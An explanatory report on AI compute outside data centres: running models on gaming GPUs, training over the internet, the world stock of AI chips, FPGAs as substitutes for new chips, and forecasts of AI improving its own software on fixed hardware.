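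Rounding makes the model slightly worse, commonly by a point or two on standard tests at 4 bits, though the loss varies with the model and the task. Tim Dettmers and Luke Zettlemoyer compared models at many levels of precision and found that 4 bits nearly always gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory, while 3 bits did worse. With 16 GB to fill, a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is therefore generally a better choice than an 8-billion-parameter one at 16 bits. Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to shrink the numbers further.

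The card also needs memory for the text it is working on. A typical 32-billion-parameter model stores about a quarter of a megabyte for each token of the conversation, so the 16 GB left on an RTX 5090 hold roughly 60,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The card has to read this stored data as well as the model, so a full memory cuts the top speed to about 56 tokens a second. These limits matter most for programs that work through long tasks on their own.

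Mixture-of-experts models require much less reading because they divide many of their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few experts for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It still needs about 15 GB of memory, but the card reads only about 1.5 GB per token, so the formula gives a limit of 1,200 tokens a second. Other delays keep the real speed well below that.

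### How far models on one card trail the frontier

Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, with the best models overall. It estimated that the models that fit on the card lagged by six to twelve months. The comparison ends in August 2025, so it doesn't show whether the gap has changed since.

Epoch AI's data for July 2025 fall near the short end of that range. The best models of this size then roughly matched o1, which OpenAI had released seven to eight months earlier, on four measures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74 per cent and o1 scored 75. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning, EXAONE scored 82 and o1 scored 84. An updated version of Qwen3 30B-A3B scored 53 on a combined index, against 52 for o1. In LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers,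 the same Qwen model was rated 1,382 and o1 was rated 1,398.

An old gaming card such as the RTX 3060 can run a capable model. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, small enough for that card, scored 61 per cent on GPQA Diamond in May 2025. GPT-4 scored 31 per cent in June 2023 with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 900 GB even at 4 bits each.

The practical lag is probably longer than these scores suggest. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests. A small model can also store fewer facts, which matters more in everyday use than in a test of reasoning. Developers also normally test the uncompressed version, but a 32-billion-parameter model fits on the card only after compression.

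Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four months in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This lag differs from the consumer-card lag because it covers open models of any size, including many that no gaming card can hold. DeepSeek's V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 GB at 4 bits each. Storing them would need eleven RTX 5090s, not counting the memory needed to process text.

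### Why training needs constant communication

A single RTX 5090 running at 30 per cent of its peak would need about a year to do the arithmetic that went into GPT-2, and about 10,000 years for GPT-4. Memory is also a problem. For each parameter, a training program usually stores the value, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections, which together take about 16 bytes. A 10-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 160 GB for training, although it takes up only 5 GB when run at 4 bits per parameter.

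The usual way to share the work is to give each machine, or tightly linked group of machines, a copy of the model and a different portion of the text. Each one calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors on its portion. The machines then average their gradients and all make the same change to their copies. Without this averaging, each would end up with a different model that had learned only from its own portion.

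For a model with 10 billion parameters, a gradient in 16-bit numbers is 20 GB, or 160 billion bits. Sending it over a 100 Mbit/s connection takes 1,600 seconds, nearly 27 minutes. Sending one at each step of a 60,000-step training run would take three years. Inside a data centre, a link that carries 50 GB a second sends the same gradient in 0.4 seconds.

Larger models make the problem worse. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over ordinary home connections, which upload at about 60 Mbit/s, would take 5,000 years. The training would require about 235,000 exchanges, each lasting eight days.

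Home machines also vary in speed, and standard training software makes every machine wait for the slowest. They disconnect without warning, too. Breakdowns are common even in data centres. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training of Llama 3 was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a faulty GPU and restart from a saved copy, but with volunteers' machines dropping out every few minutes, the run would spend most of its time restarting.

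### Exchanging updates less often

The most influential remedy is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each worker train alone for many steps before it exchanges anything. One round goes as follows:

1. Every worker starts with the same parameters.
2. Each worker trains for several hundred steps on its own data.
3. Each worker subtracts its final parameters from its starting ones, which gives the total change it has made.
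4. The workers average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every worker takes the new parameters and starts again.

The shared update also includes part of the previous rounds' updates, a technique called momentum. In Douillard and colleagues' experiments, eight workers matched the performance of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

The saving is easy to calculate. If H steps of t seconds each come before an exchange that lasts T seconds, then

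share of time spent computing = H × t ÷ (H × t + T)

Suppose each step takes 20 seconds and each exchange takes the 1,600 seconds calculated above. If the machines exchange after every step, they spend about 1 per cent of the time computing. Exchanging every 100 steps raises that to 56 per cent, and every 500 steps to 86 per cent.

DiLoCo uses computation less efficiently than a data centre because the workers' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them does not give quite the same model as training together. The loss grows with the number of workers. Epoch AI calculates from later experiments that going from one worker to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If the trend continued to 10,000 workers, a scale at which nobody has tested DiLoCo, they would need about six times as much arithmetic as a data centre to get the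 same result.

Machines can also send smaller updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose trainers divided each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each number took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. A block therefore shrank from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of 146. The machines saved what they left out and added most of it to the next update, so that small but consistent corrections would eventually add up to something large enough to send.

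Later versions also reduce waiting. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), groups of machines train independently, and a central program combines their changes without making them all stop at once. The method nearly matched the quality of standard training even when the researchers deliberately caused hardware failures throughout the run.

None of these methods removes the memory limit if every worker still needs a whole copy of the model. Another option is to split the model. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a few of the model's layers, sends its results to the machine with the next layers, and later receives corrections back. Wider models spend relatively less time communicating, because the arithmetic grows with the square of a layer's width while the results sent between machines grow only in proportion to the width. A mixture-of-experts model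 can also be split by expert. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) used this approach to train a 2-billion-parameter model over the internet on 16 separate professional graphics cards with 48 GB each.

### The largest runs over the internet

In March 2026 Lidin and colleagues claimed that Covenant-72B was the largest model anyone had trained collaboratively over the internet. The table compares it with other internet runs and two frontier models. The compute figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use a standard rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token. Those for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outside estimates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent.

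| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Arithmetic | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | 32.7 |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.1 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | not reported |
| GPT-4 (2023), in data centres | undisclosed | undisclosed | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | not comparable |
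| Grok 4 (2025), in data centres | undisclosed | undisclosed | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | not comparable |

Training Covenant-72B took about a fortieth of the arithmetic used for GPT-4 and a thousandth of that used for Grok 4. On MMLU it narrowly beat the 65.6 scored by Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres in 2023. Llama 2 did better on some other tests, including completing everyday descriptions, where it scored 84.3 against 80.6. Covenant-72B was trained on a little over half as much text, but that text was newer and probably better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged Covenant-72B a model that people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024.

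Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre accelerators, and up to 20 participants contributed to each round. INTELLECT-1 similarly used up to 112 H100s. These runs show that scattered data-centre machines can train a model together over the internet, but they don't show that gaming PCs can.

Lidin and colleagues report that the machines computed for 20 minutes at a time and then spent only 70 seconds exchanging updates. That is hard to reconcile with their stated download limit of 500 Mbit/s per participant. Each participant had to download up to 20 compressed updates of about 2 GB each, which would take more than ten minutes at that speed. Perhaps the limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs. Even with a ten-minute wait, the machines would have computed for about two-thirds of the time.

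Anyone with the hardware could join, so the organisers needed a way to detect useless or malicious work. A validator program measured whether each update reduced the model's errors on small samples of text. It also checked whether the update helped more on the participant's assigned text than on other text, since a participant who had copied someone else's work would fail this test. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

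Completing a large run is not enough to produce a good model. The version of Consilience that Lidin and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on MMLU, though its training had used five times as much arithmetic as INTELLECT-1's. Nous Research, the company behind Consilience, said in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that the run had proved that training over the internet could work at that size, and that the company would now concentrate on making good models.

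Pluralis-8B is a better test of ordinary hardware. Pluralis Research, a company that develops such methods, trained it from 14 May to 23 June 2026 and barred nearly all data-centre GPUs from joining. Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven stages so that no machine had to hold all of it. A typical machine processed a 4,096-token piece of text in about 0.28 seconds, but passing the uncompressed results between stages at 200 Mbit/s would have taken well over a second, so the system compressed them to a hundredth of their size. Machines holding the same stage averaged 5 per cent of their parameters every 20 steps while training continued, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

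The run did well technically, processing about 170,000 tokens a second, 63 per cent of what an H100 cluster with the same peak arithmetic speed would have processed. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When many left at once around step 40,000, the model's errors rose briefly and then recovered.

The machines were less ordinary than the description "predominantly consumer GPUs" suggests. Of the 330 machines contributed over the whole run, 55 per cent had gaming cards, but only about 40 per cent of those connected near the end did. The rest had professional cards. Half of the machines had more than about 500 GB of ordinary memory, whereas a gaming PC usually has 16 to 64 GB, so many were probably servers. Pluralis itself ran the first and last stages, which had about 30 per cent of the total arithmetic capacity, and some of the machines in every other stage.

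The quality of Pluralis-8B is also uncertain. Avraham and colleagues found that its training errors were only slightly higher than those of a version trained on a dedicated cluster. But the dedicated version used the same compression and stopped after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The comparison shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but it does not measure the effect of the compression. Avraham and colleagues did not aim for a state-of-the-art model.

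At the same rate, Pluralis's network would need about 71 years to do GPT-4's arithmetic. Finishing in 100 days would take a network 260 times as large. Finding that many machines could be difficult, since only 612 internet addresses tried to join Pluralis-8B during the run. But the network never had room for more than about 60 contributors at once, so that number may understate interest. Most open projects also handle only part of the problem, such as sharing data or splitting the model, according to *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026).

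Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better. In this later stage of training, an already trained model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the work is inference, so the machines making the attempts don't need to exchange gradients. They can also use a version of the model that is a few steps old while the next one downloads. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way for INTELLECT-2, and they did about four times as much computing as the machines adjusting the parameters. But the run started from QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained.

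Training over the internet is growing quickly from a small base. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier training runs. If both trends lasted, the gap would close in five or six years. Epoch AI does not expect this to happen before 2030, because the internet projects would have to gather an extraordinary amount of hardware.

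It compares them with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. At the project's peak, its machines did 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which over 100 days comes to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4 took. This comparison is generous, because machines simulating proteins can work separately, while machines training one model have to keep exchanging data. The other comparison is Bitcoin, whose miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. Mining chips can't train neural networks, but they show how much hardware scattered owners will buy when somebody pays them to run it.

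### How many chips already exist

Much more hardware exists than any of these projects has used. About 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that those from Nvidia, Google and Amazon were equivalent to 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centre then had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2 per cent of that amount.

If the stock has doubled every nine months since then, as the computing power of new chips does, it reached about 31 million H100-equivalents by autumn 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the TPUs Broadcom shipped in the third quarter alone added 2 million. These figures cover chips shipped, and the number still working depends on how long chips last.

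Gaming GPUs are more numerous than AI accelerators but much weaker. Nvidia said in early 2024 that more than 100 million PCs and workstations had its RTX graphics chips. A mid-range RTX card does perhaps 25 to 50 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, depending on how precisely it adds up the results, so 20 to 40 of them match one H100. At that rate, 100 million cards would match 2.5 to 5 million H100s. Counting newer cards and those from other makers might double that, but the total would still be well below that of the AI accelerators.

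| Group of chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators, late 2025 | about 20 million | about 16 million |
| AI accelerators, autumn 2026 | not estimated | about 31 million |
| Nvidia RTX graphics chips, early 2024 | more than 100 million | 2.5–5 million |

Most gaming cards also have only 6 to 12 GB of memory, enough for an 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. The cards are scattered among millions of homes, mostly on slow connections, and their owners use them for other things. So they could run an enormous number of small models at once, but only a small share of their combined computing power could go into training a single large one.

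Gaming chips come from the same industry as AI accelerators. TSMC makes the processors for both the RTX 5090 and the H100 on 5 nm-class processes, and Samsung made the RTX 3060's at 8 nm. The gaming cards' memory comes from the same three companies that make HBM. Using an existing gaming PC for AI doesn't require a fab to make another chip, but it does depend on chips that advanced fabs have already made. New gaming cards also compete with accelerators for factory capacity, so a shortage of AI chips can slow the growth of the ordinary hardware that might replace them.

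## Programmable chips as a substitute for new ones

An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the owner can change by loading a file, whereas a gaming card can run new programs but its circuits are fixed. Someone with a supply of FPGAs, or an AI that could design circuits, could build a new kind of AI processor, find that it was slow, and have a better version running the next day without having a new chip made. However, a circuit on an FPGA takes up much more silicon, runs more slowly and uses more energy than the same circuit on a chip made for it.

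### How an FPGA works

Most of the logic in an FPGA consists of small memories called lookup tables. A lookup table stores one output bit for every combination of its inputs, and the inputs select which bit comes out. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so a three-input table needs eight bits of memory.

Two of these tables can add one column of a binary sum. Their inputs are the digits a and b and the carry from the column to the right.

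| a | b | Carry in | Sum table | Carry table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If a and b are both 1 and the carry-in is 0, the tables give a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which is binary 10, or two. Thirty-two copies of these tables, each passing its carry to the next, add two 32-bit numbers.

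The carry table, read from top to bottom, holds 00010111. Overwriting it with 01110001 turns the adder into a subtractor that computes a minus b, with the carry now serving as a borrow. The sum table stays the same. This requires changing only four bits per column, whereas making the same change to an ordinary chip would require new masks and another fabrication run.

Real lookup tables often have six inputs and therefore 64 bits. Each table has a flip-flop beside it, which holds a single bit until the next clock tick. A dense grid of wires runs between the tables, with switches where the wires meet. A memory cell at each switch sets whether it connects them. The configuration file, or bitstream, specifies the contents of every table and the setting of every switch.

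Multipliers made from lookup tables waste a lot of space, so manufacturers build ready-made ones into the chip, along with blocks of memory. AMD's Alveo U55C, a board with a 16 nm FPGA, has about 9,000 of these multipliers. The owner can choose what to connect them to but can't add more.

To make a new circuit, a designer describes it in a programming language. Software translates the description into tables, finds a place for each one and routes the wires between them. For a large design this takes hours, and it can fail because the chip runs out of wires. Loading the finished file usually takes seconds. By comparison, customers on the shared 0.13-micron runs wait about half a year for their chips. At 16 nm a set of masks costs about $5.7 million, so a customer who wanted only 100 custom chips would pay $57,000 per chip for the masks alone.

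Getting the design right takes much longer than loading it onto the chip. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) say in *FlexLLM* that an accelerator usually takes one to two years to develop. With their library of ready-made parts, they needed less than two months and about 1,000 lines of code to build a system that runs a small language model. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Microsoft used FPGAs to run neural networks for its Bing search engine, but names the design software as the main difficulty.

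### What programmability costs

The standard measurement comes from two engineers at the University of Toronto. In *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, Kuon and Rose (2007) laid out a varied set of test circuits twice, once for a Stratix II, an FPGA that TSMC made at 90 nm for the American company Altera, and once as ASICs for a 90 nm process from STMicroelectronics. Nobody manufactured the ASICs, so their size, speed and power come from design software. The comparison counts only the parts of the FPGA that each circuit used, and it measures power with both versions at the same clock speed so that they do the same amount of work.

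The table shows the averages. Each number is the factor by which the FPGA was larger, slower or more power-hungry than the ASIC.

| Parts of the FPGA in use | Area | Delay | Power for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables and flip-flops only | 35 | 3.4 | 14 |
| The same, with multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 12 |
| The same, with memory blocks | 33 | 3.5 | 14 |
| All of these | 18 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

The delays are for the fastest FPGAs on sale. With the slowest, they were 4.1 to 4.8 times the ASIC's. To keep up with the ASIC, the FPGA needs 3.4 times as many copies of the circuit, each 35 times as large, or 119 times as much silicon, and even that assumes the work divides perfectly among the copies.

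Most of the extra area is wiring. In a model that Kuon and Rose made of an older FPGA, the tables and flip-flops filled 3.4 per cent of the space, and switches, wires and configuration memory took up the rest. This alone would make the FPGA about 29 times as large as an ASIC (100 ÷ 3.4). The wiring also makes the FPGA slower and less energy-efficient, because every signal has to pass through switches and charge longer wires.

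The averages understate the disadvantage of FPGAs in one respect, since a customer has to buy the whole chip, including the parts that the circuit doesn't use. But they overstate it for circuits that make good use of the chip's built-in blocks. Kuon and Rose estimated that a design using every block on the chip would be only about 4.7 times as large as an ASIC. Neural networks use a lot of multipliers, so they should do better than most circuits. Andrew Boutros and colleagues, also at Toronto, checked this in 2018 with accelerators for recognising images. Their FPGA versions took about nine times the area of the ASIC versions and ran roughly three to six times slower.

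If the 90 nm ratios between FPGAs and fixed circuits still hold at 16 nm, a 16 nm FPGA uses about as much energy per operation as a custom chip made somewhere between 0.13 micron and 65 nm. It needs 7.1 to 14 times as much energy as a fixed 16 nm circuit. By Khazraee and colleagues' figures, an operation at 16 nm takes 0.055 times the energy it takes at 0.13 micron, so the FPGA needs 0.39 to 0.77 times as much as a fixed 0.13-micron circuit. The FPGA's flexibility therefore cancels out roughly 9 to 14 years of progress in transistors.

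### Language models on FPGAs

FPGAs do better at running language models than these ratios suggest, because a chip that generates text for one user spends most of its time waiting for memory. *LUT-LLM* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists the specifications of two 7 nm chips, AMD's V80 FPGA and Nvidia's A100 GPU. At the clock speed that He and colleagues reached, the V80 can do 5.3 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. The A100 can do 312 trillion, 59 times as many, but it has only 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

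The fairest recent test is by Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Cruella*. Both machines read the same number of bytes for each token, and the GPU had software written for this kind of work. Running Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the U55C board produced 36.8 tokens a second at 67 watts, or about 1.8 joules per token. An A40, an 8 nm Nvidia GPU from 2020, was 2.1 times as fast. Across six models the GPU was 2.7 times as fast on average and used 1.75 times as much energy per token. Most of the researchers work at HyperAccel, a South Korean company that designs AI accelerators, yet they report that the GPU is faster.

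The result holds for one user and short texts. With 16,000 tokens of context, the GPU was 4.2 times as fast and used only 1.18 times as much energy per token. It would also gain more from serving many users at once, because it has far more spare arithmetic capacity.

He and colleagues tried to get around the V80's weak arithmetic by looking up products instead of calculating them. Their method groups the numbers in pairs, then replaces each pair of inputs with the nearest of 64 typical pairs and each pair of parameters with the nearest of 16. That leaves 64 × 16, or 1,024, possible results, which a computer can work out in advance and store in a table, as with the adder but on a larger scale.

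Running Qwen3 1.7B, the V80 then generated text 1.1 times as fast as an A100 with 4-bit parameters, and about three times as efficiently. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 33.1 to 30.8. The comparison is reasonable for a small model, but the A100 can't use its full memory bandwidth on one that small. He et al. estimated that with 32 billion parameters the V80 would run at 0.8 times the speed of the A100. They also found that GPUs with up-to-date software were 2 to 6.4 times as fast as earlier FPGA designs, some of which had been reported to beat GPUs.

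Other comparisons are less even. Zhang and colleagues' system, on a 16 nm AMD U280, ran Llama 3.2 1B at 1.64 times the speed of an A100 and 3.14 times the efficiency. But the FPGA used 4-bit numbers and the GPU 16-bit ones, so the GPU read about four times as much data for each token. Their much larger gains for the V80 are projections.

Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V2*, reports that a model with 194 million parameters generated 643 tokens a second on an Alveo U50C, another 16 nm board, using 0.044 joules per token. Nvidia's RTX 5090 generated 407 tokens a second at 0.403 joules per token. The FPGA used 8-bit parameters and skipped the ones that a given token didn't need. The GPU used 32-bit parameters and read all of them, 776 megabytes per token. Even so, the GPU's memory is fast enough for about 2,300 tokens a second, so the test used less than a fifth of what the card could do. Liu notes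 the difference in number formats and says this was not the most efficient GPU setting tested.

| Design | FPGA and GPU | FPGA's speed relative to GPU | FPGA's energy per token relative to GPU | Number formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, average of six models | U55C (16 nm), A40 (8 nm) | 0.37 | 0.57 | the same |
| He and colleagues, 1.7 billion parameters | V80 (7 nm), A100 (7 nm) | 1.1 | about 0.33 | lookup tables against 4-bit |
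| Zhang and colleagues, 1 billion | U280 (16 nm), A100 (7 nm) | 1.64 | 0.32 | 4-bit against 16-bit |
| Liu, 0.19 billion | U50C (16 nm), RTX 5090 (5 nm class) | 1.58 | 0.11 | 8-bit against 32-bit |

The FPGA's advantage over the GPU is largest when the model is small and the GPU uses high-precision numbers. In a fair comparison, the FPGA saves a modest amount of energy when serving a single user, which is still useful where power is scarce. *TeLLMe v2* (2025) reports 25 tokens a second at 4.8 watts from a small AMD board running a model with 0.73 billion parameters.

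Training depends much more on arithmetic, so the full factor of 59 applies. Matching the 8,500 H100s that could train GPT-4 in three months would take about 1.6 million V80s. Big FPGA boards are a niche product, and probably no one could collect that many.

### Early hopes

FPGAs attracted people interested in AI long before language models. In 1999 Star Bridge Systems, a small company in Utah, announced a supercomputer called the HAL-4rW1. It was supposed to have 280 of the largest FPGAs from Xilinx, then the leading maker, and do 12.8 trillion operations a second. IBM's Blue Pacific, one of the fastest computers of the day, had reached 1.2 trillion running real nuclear-weapons software.

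In *computing breakthrough*, a post to the Extropians list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) passed on a comment from the technology site Slashdot that called the figures bogus. Star Bridge's operations were additions of 4-bit numbers, and on 16-bit numbers the claimed speed fell to 3.8 trillion operations per second. The commenter suspected that the company had filled each chip with tiny adders, run them all at once and never tested the memory. He also doubted that the machine existed.

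The speed was probably attainable. At the comment's figure of about 10 nanoseconds per addition, each FPGA would have needed some 460 adders working in parallel. With eight small lookup tables per adder, that makes about 3,700 tables, and the largest Xilinx chips had several thousand. But the commenter was right that the speed figure was almost worthless as a measure of useful work, since a real program also has to fetch its numbers and do something with the results. The company did exist, and NASA later tried out one of its smaller machines, but FPGA supercomputers never replaced ordinary ones.

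Another hope was that circuits could evolve. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used 100 logic cells in a corner of a Xilinx chip to try to evolve a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one without a clock to time them. He started with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, then bred the next generation from the better ones with some random changes. After several thousand generations, which took two to three weeks, he had a circuit that separated the tones perfectly.

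The circuit used fewer than 40 of the cells, and nobody could fully explain how it worked. Some cells had no apparent connection to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It was evidently exploiting physical quirks of that piece of silicon, because it also performed worse in another part of the same chip or at a different temperature. Thompson later got sturdier circuits by testing each candidate on several chips in different conditions. The experiment showed that blind search can find designs no engineer would draw, but not that the method works for large circuits, since the task was tiny and a longer configuration has vastly more possible settings.

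Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher at the ATR laboratory in Japan, tried to build an artificial brain with programmable chips. His CAM-Brain Machine used 72 Xilinx FPGAs to evolve neural networks of up to about 1,150 neurons, each in seconds. He planned to evolve about 64,000 of these modules, link them into a brain of 75 million neurons and have it control a robot kitten. Genobyte, a company in Colorado, built the hardware around 1999. The modules learned simple jobs such as producing a particular signal, but de Garis never produced a working brain or the robot kitten. His next employer, the Belgian laboratory Starlab, went bankrupt in 2001.

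Besides its money trouble, the project had a design problem that faster hardware did not solve. The machine could evolve a module quickly once somebody had specified what it should do, but people still had to work out which 64,000 modules make a brain and how to connect them.

### What a new configuration can't change

Reprogramming can make an existing chip faster without anyone having to make a new one. The industry standardised a compact 4-bit number format in 2023, two years after the U55C came out. Yang and colleagues programmed the board with circuits that multiply these numbers directly, whereas a GPU of the same age has to convert them to 16 bits first. Text generation was 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast with the new format as with 16-bit parameters on the same circuits.

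There isn't much left to gain after that. The new circuits already read parameters at 93 per cent of the speed their memory connections allow. Other work takes up about 27 per cent of the time per token for the 8-billion-parameter model. If a perfect redesign removed all of it, the board would go from 37 to about 50 tokens a second, still well short of the A40's 77. Going faster would mean reading fewer bytes. *SwiftKV* (2026) reports 81.5 tokens a second on the same type of board, with a slightly smaller model and 4-bit parameters throughout. Compressing a model this way also speeds it up on ordinary GPUs.

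A configuration file can't make the transistors smaller, add a multiplier or widen the connection to memory, because the fab fixes these when it makes the chip. Large FPGAs are made in advanced fabs. TSMC makes the U280's chip at 16 nm and the V80's at 7 nm, and both boards carry high-bandwidth memory.

An old fab can make FPGAs, and Xilinx sold 0.13-micron ones in 2002, but these chips combine the energy penalty of an old process with that of programmable circuits. Fixed 0.13-micron circuits use about 18 times as much energy per operation as fixed 16 nm ones. A 0.13-micron FPGA would use 7 to 14 times as much as a fixed 0.13-micron circuit, or about 130 to 250 times as much as a fixed 16 nm one. Anyone with an old fab and a good design would do much better to make fixed chips and use FPGAs only to try designs out first.

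## Can an AI improve itself without new chips?

Reprogramming an FPGA makes a model somewhat faster, but the silicon limits the gain. Better AI software has produced far larger gains on the same chips, and AI systems now write part of that software. If they could do all the research, each model could help produce a better successor on the same hardware. It is uncertain how far that process could go before it needed more computing power.

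### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research group Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or use robots to build more chip factories. Each would produce more capable AI, which could then do the same work better.

The table gives their estimates. The last column shows the factor by which each loop could multiply effective computation before reaching physical limits. Effective computation counts better software as if it were extra hardware, so a program that gets the same result with half the arithmetic doubles effective computation.

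| What AI improves | Delay | Chance that progress keeps accelerating | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | a day for some changes to a finished model, about 3 months to train a new one | 50% | 10^12 |
| Chip technology | weeks until a fab starts on a new design, about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist | 65% | 10^6 |
| Chip production | years, to build new fabs | 80% | 10^5 |

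Only the software loop can run without new chips. The chip-technology loop needs new chips but can use existing factories, at least while the improvements are to chip design. A better lithography machine takes longer to help, because ASML has to build it and a chipmaker has to install it.

Davidson and colleagues call their odds and limits very rough, and the software limit is the least certain. They assume that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP to train, and estimate that a person learns with about 10^24 FLOP. This difference accounts for a factor of 10^5 in the software limit. The remaining factor of 10^7 is a guess about how far software could surpass the brain.

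### Better software on the same chips

The strongest evidence for the software loop is that old results now take far less computation to reproduce. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), better algorithms cut the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A single RTX 5090 would need a year to repeat GPT-2's original training. If the whole saving carried over to that card, it could match GPT-2 in about half a day.

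Running a model now takes less computation too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on the GPQA Diamond science questions falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, the same chips could run 3.2 times as many copies of an equally good AI researcher as they could the year before.

People did most of this work. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI could take it over. He puts the chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more. One of his examples is a test in which Anthropic's models speed up the training program for a small language model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude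 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026.

That is a remarkable improvement in a year, but the starting program was unoptimised, whereas AI companies have already tuned their own training code. This kind of research is also unusually easy to automate because a computer can check the program's speed. In PostTrainBench, a broader test, AI systems take small models that have only learned to predict text and train them further to do particular tasks. The best systems scored 25 to 28 per cent in the spring of 2026, while versions produced by human researchers scored 51 per cent.

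Clark doubts that AI can yet invent radical new ideas, but thinks it may not have to. He argues that most progress comes from making a working system bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This describes well how the field has advanced, but it is a weak argument for progress on fixed hardware, because making a system bigger usually takes more computing power.

Easy gains can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, code that carries out one operation on a chip. If a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as fast. The same limit applies when AI can improve only part of a process. If two stages of training each take half of the computation and AI eliminates the computation for one, the whole process still needs half as much as before. They expect these limits to produce spurts of progress that stall until AI also learns to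 improve the neglected part.

### How much each improvement buys

An AI that improves its own software need not improve at a growing rate. Economists describe the difference with a ratio:

r = doublings of efficiency ÷ doublings of research effort

When AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. If r is above 1, those extra researchers bring about the next doubling sooner. If r is below 1, the next doubling takes longer, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. In the simplest case, where researchers never duplicate one another's work and nothing else holds them up,

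time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Estimates of r from different fields fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take about ten years at an r of 0.83, five years at 1 and three years at 1.2.

So an AI could keep improving without new chips even if the loop were too weak to accelerate. Much of the debate is about acceleration, which matters greatly for how much warning people would have but is harder to achieve than improvement.

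Tadepalli argues that one ratio is not enough, because many weak researchers cannot replace a brilliant one. He separates efficiency, which is how much work AI gets out of a chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

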